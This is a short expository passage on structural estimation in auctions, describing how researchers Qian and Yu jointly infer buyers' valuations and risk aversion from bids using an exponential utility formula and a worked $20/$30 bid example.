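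The program built its own simulator from data, which is the step that Rust expected to need human understanding. People supplied the rest of the structure. They assumed that a buyer gains the difference between the valuation and the price, shares the program's expectations about the market, and values an uncertain gain $R$ at

$$U=-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma R}\big]$$

where $\gamma$ measures dislike of risk. Suppose a bid of $30 is certain to succeed and a bid of $20 succeeds half the time. Someone who bids $30 may not mind risk and value the item at more than $40, or may value it at $35 and dislike risk, with a $\gamma$ of 0.1. Qian and Yu estimate both numbers together from each buyer's bids, using the formula they chose to tell a high valuation from caution.
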